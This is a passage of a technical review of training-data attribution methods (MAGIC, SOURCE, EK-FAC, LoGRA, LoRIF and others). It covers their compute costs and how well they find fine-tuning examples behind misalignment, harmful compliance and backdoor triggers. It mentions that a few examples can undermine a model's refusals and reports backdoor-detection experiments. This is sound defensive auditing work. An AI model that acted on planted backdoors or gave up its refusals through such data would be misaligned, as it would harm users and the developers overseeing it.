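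A few examples in alignment data are therefore most likely to have a lasting effect if they train a behaviour the model is already capable of, in a context that the other examples don't cover. Complying with harmful requests in an unusual format is one such behaviour. The 88 questions and answers about the Swiss AI Charter in Apertus 1.5 are closer to rare facts, since the model has to learn what the charter says. If this is right, 88 examples would be more likely to undermine a model's refusals than to teach it the charter.

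## Gradient-based attribution: how it works and what it costs

Gradient-based methods estimate influence without retraining the model on a smaller dataset. They compare the gradient of a query with the gradients of the training examples. The methods differ in how they treat the training that comes after an example. The most exact method follows an example's effect through every later step, while the crudest ignores those steps.

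### Differentiating through the whole training run

The influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid this assumption by treating the whole training run as one long formula. Each training example $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss, so 1 means ordinary training and 0 means removal. They also fix the starting parameters, the order of the examples and every other random choice. The behaviour of the finished model is then a function $f(w)$ of the weights alone, and

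$$\text{influence}(i)\approx\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\quad\text{with all weights at 1}$$

MAGIC computes these derivatives by training the model, then working backwards from the last step. It begins with the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the final parameters. At each step, it reloads the model and batch from that point in training and calculates how the behaviour would respond to a small change in the weight of each example in the batch. It then converts the gradient into one with respect to the parameters one step earlier and repeats. An example's score is the sum of its contributions over all the steps in which it appeared.

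The backward pass needs the state of the model at every step, including the running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for each parameter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each state takes about 84 GB, so saving every state of a 10,000-step run would take 840 TB. MAGIC saves only a few states and recomputes the others as needed. The number saved grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Bergson, the software library from Quirke and colleagues, also has a version that recomputes less but saves on the order of the square root of the number of steps (about 100 states here, or 8.4 TB).

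In practice, one MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Ilyas and Engstrom traced a single prediction of a small image classifier in 15 minutes on one A100 GPU. The approximate methods EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times longer because they require a large fixed amount of computation. But that amount hardly grows with the number of queries, whereas MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each one.

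One backward pass can serve many queries if the auditor only needs their combined result. If 500 test questions reveal a fault, a single pass gives each training example's influence on the average over all 500. Examples that matter for only a few of the questions may not stand out in that average. Ranking the training examples separately for each question would take 500 passes. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to recover the 500 rankings from 50 passes, each on a different mixture of the queries. On a language model with 92 million parameters, their better method for this kept only about 39% of MAGIC's accuracy.

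MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights must not greatly change the derivatives. Many standard training set-ups don't meet this condition, and finding a variant that does can take some work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps beforehand is usually enough, although the method then can't attribute anything to the data in those steps. This is less of a problem for fine-tuning, because it starts from a pretrained model.

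*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes doing most of the computation in advance, so that predicting the effect of any deletion is quick afterwards. Preparation time and storage grow with the inverse square of the permitted error, so making predictions ten times more precise takes about a hundred times as much of each. The proof relies on an assumption about the stability of training, which Gunn has checked only in a minimal set of experiments with a tiny language model.

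### Approximating the run from a few checkpoints

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, which replaces the thousands of training steps with a few segments. Within each segment, it treats each example's average gradient, the curvature and the learning rate as constant. It needs only a handful of checkpoints, saved copies of the model from different points in training (six in the paper's experiments).

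Suppose an example has moved the parameters slightly in a direction with curvature $\sigma$. Each later step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies that displacement by $1-\eta\sigma$, so about $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$ of it remains after $K$ steps. Later training therefore erases an example's effect quickly in directions of high curvature and slowly in flat ones. This fits the finding that training on clean but unrelated text weakens a backdoor only slowly.

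Adding up these remaining effects for an example that could appear at any step in the segment gives the factor by which SOURCE multiplies its gradient in that direction:

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

This factor is close to $1/\sigma$ in a steeply curved direction, as in the influence function. In a nearly flat direction it can't exceed $\eta K$, because a short run can't move the parameters far. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, a curvature of 0.0001 gives a factor of about 10, whereas the undamped influence function gives 10,000.

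The influence function with a damping of $1/(\eta K)$, or 0.1 in this case, gives nearly the same result. Damping can therefore account for the length of training as well as stabilize the calculation. It can hide the effect of rare examples, but in a short training run some of that effect never had time to develop. SOURCE calculates the amount of damping from the length of the run, while users of influence functions usually choose it by a rule of thumb.

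SOURCE can also estimate an example's effect across several stages of training, which an ordinary influence function can't do. To estimate how a supervised example affects the model after DPO, it calculates the example's effect at the end of the supervised stage and multiplies it by the fraction that remains after DPO in each direction. This takes roughly as much compute as an EK-FAC influence function times the number of checkpoints. Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models of up to 120 million parameters.

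### Factoring the curvature

An influence function uses only the finished model, so it has to invert the Hessian instead of following the training steps. Older methods often needed thousands of iterations per query to do this, and each iteration took at least as much compute as a gradient. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the inversion practical for language models with up to 52 billion parameters by using an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

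EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and uses a version of the Hessian that never has negative curvature. In a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, the gradient from one token is the product of two vectors: the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. If the two are statistically independent, two much smaller matrices determine the layer's curvature. $A$ records how the inputs vary together and $S$ does the same for the output gradients. The inverse curvature times a query gradient $V$ is then

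$$S^{-1}\,V\,A^{-1}$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have about 2 quadrillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 138 million. The independence assumption is not quite true, so EK-FAC corrects for it by finding the main directions of $A$ and $S$ and measuring the actual curvature along each combination of them. It then adds the damping to each measured value. Storing the result takes about four times as much memory as the layer's parameters.

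The auditor fits this approximation once per model. For each query, the method multiplies the query's gradient by the inverse curvature, then takes the dot product of the result with every training example's gradient. Multiplying the query gradients rather than the training gradients saves much computation because there are far fewer queries than training examples.

Most of the compute then goes to the gradients of the training examples. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing them for an entire pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, or millions of dollars, and they would have to be recomputed for each new query. They tried two ways to reduce this computation. One was to preselect the 10,000 training texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses influential texts that are worded differently. Such a filter would probably miss the advice on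 car maintenance that led a model to suggest robbing a bank. The other was to process hundreds of queries in one pass over the data, which required compressing the query gradients to fit them in memory.

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a full pass, but EK-FAC can still be slow. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran it on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) with 232,585 training texts. Fitting the curvature took 7 hours, and scoring a batch of 487 queries took another 20. They attribute the 20 hours to recomputing the gradients. However, another method in the same paper computed and compressed the gradients of all the texts in about 15 minutes, so much of the time may come from how the software handles full-size gradients, and a better implementation could be considerably faster.

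### Storing compressed gradients

An auditor who expects to run many attribution queries can compute each training example's gradient once and save it, but this is impractical without compression. At two bytes per number, one example's gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB, so a set of 2.2 million examples would need about 31 petabytes.

TRAK, from 2023, compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, which the influence formula uses. For large models, the size of the random matrix becomes a problem. Reducing the gradient of the layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs to 2,752 numbers would take a matrix with 124 billion entries.

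LoGRA (2024) keeps the layer's gradient as a table and compresses its two sides separately. It reduces the 4,096 inputs to 32 and the 11,008 outputs to 86, which also leaves 2,752 numbers, but its two random matrices together have only about a million entries. TrackStar is a similar method that adjusts the curvature and the lengths of the gradients. It is intended mainly for finding the documents from which a model learned a fact.

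All three methods then estimate the curvature from the compressed gradients. If the rows of $G$ are the compressed gradients of all the training examples, the score of a training example with gradient $g_z$ for a query with gradient $g_q$ is

$$g_q^{\top}\left(G^{\top}G+\lambda I\right)^{-1}g_z$$

where $\lambda$ is the damping. LoGRA and TrackStar do this for each layer and add up the results.

Li and colleagues identify two bottlenecks that grow with $D$, the number of values kept per layer. The first is the store, which grows in proportion to $D$. Loading it took 96% of LoGRA's query time on GPT-2. The second is the curvature matrix, which has $D\times D$ entries. In GPT-2's largest layers, keeping a quarter of the inputs and outputs gives a $D$ of 147,456 and an 87 GB matrix for each layer. But a small $D$ makes the scores much less accurate, so users have had to choose between accuracy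 and efficiency.

### Making the store smaller

LoRIF reduces the size of the store by replacing each compressed gradient table with the product of two thin ones:

$$\tilde G\approx u\,v^{\top}$$

With rank 1, $u$ and $v$ are single columns, so an 86-by-32 table can be stored as 118 numbers instead of 2,752. This works because a gradient is a sum over an example's tokens, and the contributions of different tokens tend to be similar.

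The saving can be calculated for OLMo-3-7B, which has 32 blocks, each with four matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and three of 4,096 by 11,008. With the settings above, LoGRA keeps $4\times1{,}024+3\times2{,}752=12{,}352$ numbers per block, or 395,264 per example. At two bytes per number, 2.2 million examples take about 1,620 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 GB). LoRIF keeps $4\times64+3\times118=610$ numbers per block, or 19,520 per example, so the same examples take about 80 GiB. Li and colleagues measured 1,639 GiB for LoGRA and 81 GiB for LoRIF.

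In OLMo-3-7B, the rank-1 version captures only 31 to 39% of a compressed gradient's squared norm, depending on the type of layer. But Li and colleagues found that a given amount of storage is usually better used for a larger $D$ than for a more accurate copy of each gradient.

LoRIF avoids the $D\times D$ matrix with a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the $r$ directions in which the training gradients vary most. If $V_r$ holds these directions and $\sigma_i$ is the size of $G$ along the $i$-th, an algebraic rule called the Woodbury identity gives the inverse directly:

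$$\left(G^{\top}G+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\approx\frac1\lambda\left[I-V_r\,\text{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}\right)V_r^{\top}\right]$$

The memory required per layer falls from $D^2$ to $Dr$ numbers, or from 31 billion to 45 million for the largest layers of OLMo-3-7B at LoRIF's most accurate setting. On GPT-2, with $D$ held fixed, the rank-1 store cut the time for a batch of queries from 211 to 11 seconds, and the truncated SVD cut it to 7.

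The truncation keeps the directions that many examples share, but it doesn't rule out finding rare examples, because the formula still includes the other directions. It treats them all as perfectly flat, with the same weight of $1/\lambda$. The earlier compression is a bigger problem for rare examples. The leverages of all the examples add up to the number of dimensions. The layer above has only 2,752 dimensions left for 2.2 million examples, so at most 2,752 examples can be alone in their direction in that layer.

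Damping further lowers the scores of rare examples. Li and colleagues set LoGRA's damping to a tenth of the average curvature. If all gradients have the same size, this equals the curvature that about 80 examples would contribute in the layer above. Damping then makes the score of an example that shares its direction with no others about 80 times smaller, but the score of an example that shares its direction with 249 others only 1.3 times smaller. This makes a unique example harder to find, but it also stops unique examples from crowding out a group of 250 at the top of the ranking.

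### What the stores cost in practice

Li and colleagues measured the computing resources shown in the table. Each batch contains 487 queries for GPT-2 and 1,000 for the other models. The GPT-2 and OLMo figures are for one H200, a recent data-centre GPU, while preparation for Apertus-70B used two. If a model has two LoRIF rows, the second is for a larger and more accurate version of LoRIF.

| Model and training examples | Method | Stored gradients | Time per batch of queries | Preparation |
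|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 233,000 | EK-FAC | none (2.1 GiB of curvature data) | 20 hours | 7 hours |
| | LoGRA | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 37 minutes |
| | LoRIF | 17 GiB | 26 seconds | 48 minutes |
| | LoRIF | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 6 hours |
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million | LoGRA | 1,639 GiB | 13 minutes | 68 hours |
| | LoRIF | 81 GiB | 36 seconds | 68 hours |
| | LoRIF | 647 GiB | 8 minutes | 72 hours |
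| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million | LoGRA | 1,815 GiB | 18 minutes | 180 hours |
| | LoRIF | 334 GiB | 4 minutes | 186 hours |
| | LoRIF | 1,335 GiB | 14 minutes | 200 hours |

On OLMo-3-7B, the 81 GiB store scored slightly lower than LoGRA's 1,639 GiB store on the paper's measure of quality, a difference about the size of the margin of error. The 647 GiB store scored 1.8 times as high as LoGRA's. But EK-FAC was the most accurate of the methods on GPT-2, so the faster ones lose some accuracy.

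Nearly all of the preparation time for the two larger models goes into one pass over the training data to compute the gradients. LoRIF doesn't reduce this time, and its larger settings add to it. Preparation for Apertus-70B takes at most about 400 GPU-hours. If an H200 rents for \$3 an hour, that is about \$1,200, and the 72 GPU-hours for OLMo-3-7B cost about \$220.

For those figures, Li and colleagues cut every example off after 1,024 tokens for OLMo-3-7B and 512 for Apertus-70B. The OLMo set, Dolci Think SFT, trains a model to reason at length before it answers, so the cut probably removes the final answer from many examples. A harmful passage after the cut would not affect the example's score, so an audit could miss it. Including the full text would raise the cost at least in proportion to its length.

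### Leaving out the curvature

The simplest gradient methods skip the inverse Hessian. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, compare two of them, the dot product and the cosine:

$$g_q^{\top}g_z\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{g_q^{\top}g_z}{\lVert g_q\rVert\,\lVert g_z\rVert}$$

The dot product favours examples with large gradients, while the cosine compares only the gradients' directions. Neither accounts for how the other training examples resist a change to the model. In Koh and Liang's classifier of handwritten digits, leaving this out reversed the sign of many influence estimates.

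Leaving out the curvature saves little time once the gradients are stored. On GPT-2, the dot product took 210 seconds per batch and LoGRA took 211, because both have to load the same files. Leaving it out does save memory. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, Bergson could run the dot product on a 72-billion-parameter model, but could run EK-FAC only on a 14-billion-parameter one.

Other methods keep some of the curvature without building the matrix. DataInf inverts a very simple matrix for each training example and averages the inverses, which approximates inverting the average. The error is smaller when a layer has few trainable parameters, so DataInf suits LoRA adapters. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples many slightly different versions of the trained model and estimates influence from how the losses change together,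 without inverting a matrix.

Another common way to reduce computation is to use the gradients of only some layers, but researchers disagree about which ones. Earlier work recommended the first layers, where the model represents individual words. Vitel and Chhabra found that the middle attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, were better at detecting mislabelled examples. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread fairly evenly across the network on average, but that the middle layers responded to more abstract similarities. This gives auditors a reason to include the middle layers when they are looking for a general attitude rather than particular wording.

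### Turning a judged behaviour into a query

All of these methods need a query that can be differentiated with respect to the audited model's parameters. The probability of a particular answer can be, but many behaviours that matter for safety don't correspond to any particular answer. An auditor may only have another model's classification of an answer as misaligned or not, which can't be differentiated in this way.

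Bergson borrows a solution from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The auditor has the model answer the same prompt several times, and a judge gives each answer $y_j$ a score $R_j$ for how strongly it shows the behaviour. With $m$ answers and an average score of $\bar R$, the query gradient is, up to a constant factor,

$$\nabla\phi=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(R_j-\bar R\right)\nabla\log\pi(y_j\mid x)$$

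The attribution method starts with the parameter change that would make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. To compute this change, each answer is weighted by its score minus the average score. If one answer in four is misaligned and scores 1 while the others score 0, the misaligned answer gets a weight of 0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. The method then finds the training examples that pushed the model in that direction. Researchers have used this to trace emergent misalignment to its training data.

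The gradient is zero if all the answers in a group get the same score, so the model has to show the behaviour in some answers but not others. If one in 1,000 answers is misaligned, a group of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of containing one. The auditor would have to sample many more answers or find prompts that bring out the behaviour more often.

### Adapters, checkpoints and preference pairs

Training a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model reduces the computing resources every method needs. A rank-32 adapter on all the matrices of OLMo-3-7B has about 80 million parameters, roughly 80 times fewer than the matrices. Each state that MAGIC saves then takes about 1 GB instead of 84 GB, so a hundred fit on an ordinary disk. If the developer fine-tuned the whole model, however, an auditor would have to train an adapter on the same data as a stand-in. The scores would describe the stand-in, which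 might not have learned the same things from the same examples.

MAGIC and SOURCE need information from during training, which a developer can save but an outsider usually can't get. Quirke and colleagues note that for open models such as Llama and Qwen, where only the final checkpoint is available, the two methods work only for fine-tuning that the auditor carries out. EK-FAC, LoGRA, TrackStar, LoRIF and the plain dot product can work from the final checkpoint, but the auditor still needs the training data.

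The figures in the table are for plain text (GPT-2) and supervised examples (the other two models). A preference pair also has a single gradient, which depends on the difference between the gradients of the two answers, so the same methods can in principle be applied to DPO data. Processing two answers per pair should roughly double the compute. But Bergson's list of supported losses doesn't include DPO, and Li and colleagues didn't test LoRIF on preference pairs, so auditing preference data would take some extra engineering.

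### Is computation still the obstacle?

Computation is no longer a serious obstacle to getting approximate scores for a fine-tuning set. Computing a gradient for every example takes about as much work as one training pass through the data, which the developer has already done at least once. Li and colleagues processed about nine examples per second on OLMo-3-7B. At that speed, one GPU would take 11 minutes for a set of 6,000 examples and roughly 16 hours for the 259,922 preference pairs in Dolci, if each pair counts as two examples. Longer texts would take more time, but probably still days rather than months.

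The main limit on MAGIC, the most exact method, is now the number of faults to trace separately. Tracing one fault takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. A developer who can train the model can usually manage that for an important fault, especially with an adapter. Tracing hundreds of faults separately would take hundreds of times as much compute, so a broad audit still has to rely on approximations that need less.

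## How well influence scores predict the effect of removing data

The only way to check influence scores properly is to retrain the model without some of its data. This takes so much compute that most of the evidence comes from models with about 100 million parameters or fewer. On those models, MAGIC predicts the effects of removing data almost perfectly, but the methods fast enough for a broad audit predict only a small part of those effects.

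### Three tests of a score

The most common test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and train a model on each subset $S_m$. For a given query, they compare each model's behaviour with the sum of the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in its subset:

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\left(\phi(\text{trained on } S_m),\ \sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i\right)$$

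Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation across the subsets. It is 1 if the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance. Researchers average $\rho$ over many queries. Only the order matters, so a method can have a high LDS even if it underestimates every effect by the same factor. Researchers can use each retrained model to test all the scores at once, so a few hundred models are enough.

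Leave-one-out retraining retrains the model without a single example and measures the change, which is the definition of that example's influence. But the change is usually tiny compared with the random differences between training runs, so each measurement takes many runs.

The tail-patch score tests influence scores without retraining the model. Researchers take the examples with the highest influence scores for a query, train the finished model on them for one more step, and measure how much the probability of the query's answer rises. A rise shows that training on the examples makes the answer more likely, but not that the model would have behaved differently without them. An example that taught the model the behaviour can have a low tail-patch score because the finished model has little left to learn from it. An example can also have a high score when hundreds of others teach the same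 thing, so that removing it alone would change little.

### Results on small models

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and tested four methods on 50 queries. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.983, compared with 0.387 for SOURCE, 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.184 for TrackStar. They also report ordinary correlations, which can be squared to give the share of the variation between retrained models that each method predicts: 96% for MAGIC, 19% for SOURCE, 9% for EK-FAC and 4% for TrackStar.

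MAGIC is probably more accurate than other methods partly because it predicts the result of one particular training run, with every random choice held fixed. Its predictions would probably be less accurate if a developer retrained with the data in a different order.

The table includes two other experiments. Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, used 100 random halves of a GPT-2 training set and averaged five models for each half. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 100 random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences.

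| Method | GPT-2 (Bergson) | GPT-2 (LoRIF) | Pythia-14M |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | | |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | | |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.394 | 0.221 |
| LoRIF, largest store | | 0.343 | |
| LoGRA, largest store | | 0.312 | |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.262 | |
| Gradient dot product | | 0.058 | 0.198 |
| Bayesian influence function | | | 0.110 |
| Similarity of representations | | 0.010 | |

Scores are comparable only within a column. EK-FAC's scores range from 0.22 to 0.39, partly because the experiments differ in how much random variation they average out. How much curvature helps also varies. On GPT-2, LoGRA scored five times as high as the dot product with the same amount of storage. On Pythia-14M, EK-FAC scored only slightly higher than the dot product, and the standard deviations were above 0.1.

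Li and colleagues also ran a leave-one-out test with 1,024 training sequences. They chose 50 of the sequences at random. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all 1,024 sequences and 50 models that each left out a different one of the chosen sequences, or 2,550 models in all. Models with the same seed had the same starting weights and the same order of examples. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA.

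The scores are therefore informative about single examples, but the test was much easier than an audit. Each sequence was about a thousandth of the data, rather than the millionth it might be in an audit, and the researchers averaged both the effects and the scores over 50 seeds. The test is also weak for rare examples because the researchers chose which sequences to remove at random. If a query depended on one particular sequence, that sequence had only a 5% chance of being among the 50 chosen for removal.

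### Larger models

For models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Li and colleagues could report only tail-patch scores, which measure how much one training step on the top-ranked examples raises the probability of the model's answer. On OLMo-3-7B, with eight examples per step, the increase was 0.99% for LoRIF with its larger store, 0.55% for LoGRA, 0.41% for the dot product and 0.14% for similarity of representations. On Apertus-70B, with 48 examples per step, it was 0.39% for the larger version of LoRIF and 0.18% for LoGRA.

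These figures rank the methods but don't show how accurate any of them is, because a tail-patch score has no known maximum. Li and colleagues justify using it by showing that LDS and tail-patch scores rise together on GPT-2. That evidence comes from one small model, and representation similarity did not fit the pattern well. A tail patch is a gradient step, so it favours methods that choose examples by their gradients. Li and colleagues also had to tune that step's learning rate by hand.

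Compression is another reason for caution about the large models. On GPT-2, reducing LoGRA's store from 575 to 36 GiB lowered its LDS from 0.312 to 0.137. In another comparison, replacing each stored gradient table with LoRIF's rank-1 version lowered the LDS from 0.353 to 0.207. LoRIF's results for the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models all use this rank-1 compression.

### What influence functions estimate

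*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the original influence function, which assumes that training has reached a minimum, performs poorly in practice. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues argued that the usual damped version answers a different question from leave-one-out retraining. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters of the model as it stands. The formula approximates the effect of $\epsilon$ on the solution of this problem:

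$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the model's prediction on training example $i$ has moved from its current value. The last term keeps the parameters close to their current values, and its strength $\lambda$ is the damping. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the current parameters are the solution even if training stopped early, so the formula no longer requires a converged model. Removing $z$ corresponds to a negative $\epsilon$, so a higher loss on $z$ lowers the objective.

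The influence function therefore estimates how the model would change if it forgot $z$ while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. *Steering by Influence* (2026) restates the result that, with damping and a Hessian that has no negative curvature, the formula gives the exact influence for this problem rather than a failed approximation to retraining. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) summarizes experiments in which influence functions matched this constrained measure better than they matched leave-one-out retraining.

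This is a good defence of the mathematics but less helpful to an auditor. The constrained answer may be enough to explain the current model, but a developer who plans to delete data and retrain needs to know what retraining will do, and the new model may end up far from the old one. Masking also affects the constrained problem. If 249 similar examples remain, keeping the predictions on them almost unchanged also prevents the model from forgetting the 250th.

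### Random variation between runs

Training involves chance, so even a perfect attribution method could fail to predict the result of a single retraining. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as drawing one model at random from a distribution. Attribution should then predict how the distribution changes when an example is removed.

On this view, leave-one-out retraining results may be too noisy to show the effect of one example, so low correlations with them don't prove that influence functions are wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that common methods could approximate the leave-one-out distribution well in small experiments.

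An example can also change how much the outcome varies between training runs without changing the average much. In a simple regression, removing one point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. LDS measures effects on the average, so a method would score little higher for finding this point. In alignment data, such an example might affect how reliably a developer gets a safe model from the same training procedure.

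Influence scores also vary between training runs. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn (which adds up gradient dot products from several checkpoints) give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changes. An auditor can average scores over several runs, but that multiplies the compute required.

Kreer and colleagues found a similar problem with LDS. They repeated an entire experiment on CIFAR-10 five times with different seeds. Within each repetition, the scores for EK-FAC, the dot product and their own method were consistent with one another, but they varied substantially between repetitions. They suggest that either LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual examples. Agreement between two attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

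Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, after enough training, differentiating through the whole run gives nearly the same result as an influence function, even if the loss has many minima. In a small regression experiment, the correlation between the two reached about 90%. The proof assumes that an example doesn't push the parameters in directions where the loss is completely flat, and that the curvature in other directions is not arbitrarily small. Rare examples have much of their influence in nearly flat directions, where training takes longest to settle, so the theorem gives the least support for using influence functions on them.

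### Do influence functions fail on language models?

The strongest negative results come from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. They then checked whether each method ranked the harmful training examples highest for new harmful answers from the models.

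The table shows their results for Llama 2. The first number in each cell is how often the top-ranked example was harmful, and the second is the share of the 20 harmful examples that appeared in the top 20. LiSSA approximates the inverse Hessian by repeated steps.

| Method | 20 harmful of 40 | 20 harmful of 80 | 20 harmful of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 95.0% / 65.4% | 29.2% / 32.8% | 0.1% / 13.4% |
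| LiSSA | 95.0% / 65.5% | 40.8% / 33.8% | 0.3% / 14.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% / 58.8% | 52.5% / 24.0% | 7.3% / 13.6% |
| Similarity of representations | 97.5% / 97.9% | 97.5% / 49.7% | 97.7% / 51.3% |

The influence methods were only slightly better than a random ranking, which would put 8% of the harmful examples in the top 20 of 250. Their performance fell as the share of harmful examples shrank, and that share would be much smaller still in a real fine-tuning set. Comparing the model's internal representations of the query and the training examples worked far better, although on Mistral it placed only 16% of the harmful examples in the top 20.

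The results for backdoors were similar. With one trigger in the training data, the influence methods ranked an example with the right trigger first in 72 to 82% of cases. With five different triggers, this fell to 16 to 43%, while the rate for similarity of representations stayed above 95%.

Li, Zhao and colleagues give three explanations. The first is that damping makes the inverse Hessian almost useless. They argue that the Hessian of a large model has low rank, so the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the formula reduces to a dot product. But low rank alone does not guarantee this. In a direction with curvature $h$, the damped inverse is $1/(h+\lambda)$ instead of $1/\lambda$, and the two differ greatly wherever $h$ is well above the damping $\lambda$. A few such directions can matter a great deal if many gradients point along them. The gap between LoGRA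 and the dot product on GPT-2 suggests that these directions do matter, at least in that model.

They also found that the accuracy of influence methods was unstable during fine-tuning. They attribute this to the difficulty of knowing when a model has converged. The instability fits the inconsistent scores that *f-INE* reports.

Their most fundamental objection is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. This result isn't evidence against influence functions, which also use the direction of the change. The formula multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the query, so two changes of equal size can have very different predicted effects.

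A bigger weakness is that the study assumes the harmful examples are the most influential, without removing them one at a time to check. The 20 harmful examples teach much the same thing, so removing one might change very little, and a low score for each could be correct. The gradients may also be small because the model has already learned the examples. Similarity of representations was best at finding the harmful examples, yet its LDS on GPT-2 was only 0.010, so a method can find examples that resemble the behaviour and still hardly predict the effect of retraining without them.

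The study still matters for audits because an auditor wants to find all 20 harmful examples, and a method that ranks them low is unhelpful even if each score is accurate. But the study tested only a few influence methods, which did not include EK-FAC, SOURCE or MAGIC. The results show that some methods that use little compute fail at this task, not that influence on language models is impossible to estimate.

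Bayesian influence functions, which Kreer and colleagues compute by sampling altered versions of the trained model, don't need a single minimum. The influence of example $i$ is

$$-\operatorname{Cov}\left(L_i,\phi\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on the example and the covariance runs over the sampled models. If the loss on an example and the loss on a query tend to rise and fall together, training on the example should help with the query. The method matched EK-FAC on CIFAR-10, but on Pythia-14M its LDS was half as high, even after a wide search for good settings. Kreer and colleagues blame the difficulty of sampling from language models and expect better samplers to close the gap. Their method also needs a term that keeps the samples near the trained model. This term works much like damping, so it may hide rare examples in the same way.

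### Removing groups

Koh and colleagues tested how well adding up the influence scores of individual examples predicts the effect of removing them as a group. They used five datasets and logistic regression, a simple classifier whose training loss has a single minimum. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples, and filled many of them with similar examples to maximize the error. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was still between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small.

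Summed influence scores also predicted the effect of removing groups that arose naturally. In a set of 392,702 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing each worker's examples was 0.77 to 0.86. Removing the most prolific worker's 35,000 examples made the model less accurate, as the scores had predicted.

Koh and colleagues could not explain why the predictions worked so well. They constructed artificial datasets in which the predicted and actual effects had opposite signs, so good results on real data are not guaranteed. Recalculating the curvature without the removed group takes more computation, but it gave much more accurate estimates on most of their datasets. The same correction recovers the true effect in the ridge example. However, the auditor has to choose the group first, and the experiments don't show whether the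 pattern holds for neural networks.

### Does a good LDS mean that a method finds rare examples?

A good LDS is almost no evidence that a method can find a small group of redundant examples. In the ridge example with a penalty of 5, 250 rare examples give their feature a weight of 0.98. A random half of the data contains about 125 of them, which gives a weight of 0.96, and in about 95% of random halves the weight lies between 0.956 and 0.966. The retrained models therefore behave almost identically, and a method could give every member of the group a score of zero without lowering its LDS much. Removing the whole group would lower the weight to zero, but the chance that a random half omits all 250 examples is one in $2^{250}$.

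LDS is more informative about a single decisive example, because about half of the subsets contain it. But the average LDS may still not reveal that a method missed the example. Suppose one example accounts for half of the variance in a query's result, and thousands of examples with small effects account for the rest. A method that finds the decisive example and scores all the others zero has a Pearson correlation of 0.71, the same as a method that misses the decisive example and gets all the others exactly right. And if only one query in 50 depends on a single example, missing that example barely changes the average over all queries.

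To test a method on a small group of examples, researchers have to remove the ones it ranks highest. Li and colleagues did this with 232,585 blocks of Wikipedia text and ten queries, retraining GPT-2 three times for each removal. Removing the top 128 blocks for a query, or 0.06% of the data, raised the query's perplexity by 0.87 with LoRIF's ranking and by 0.90 with LoGRA's. Removing the 128 lowest-ranked blocks lowered it by less than 0.1. Removing the top 1%, or 2,325 blocks, raised perplexity by 2.87 with LoRIF, so each of the first 128 blocks accounted, on average, for about seven times as much of the increase as each of the next 2,197.

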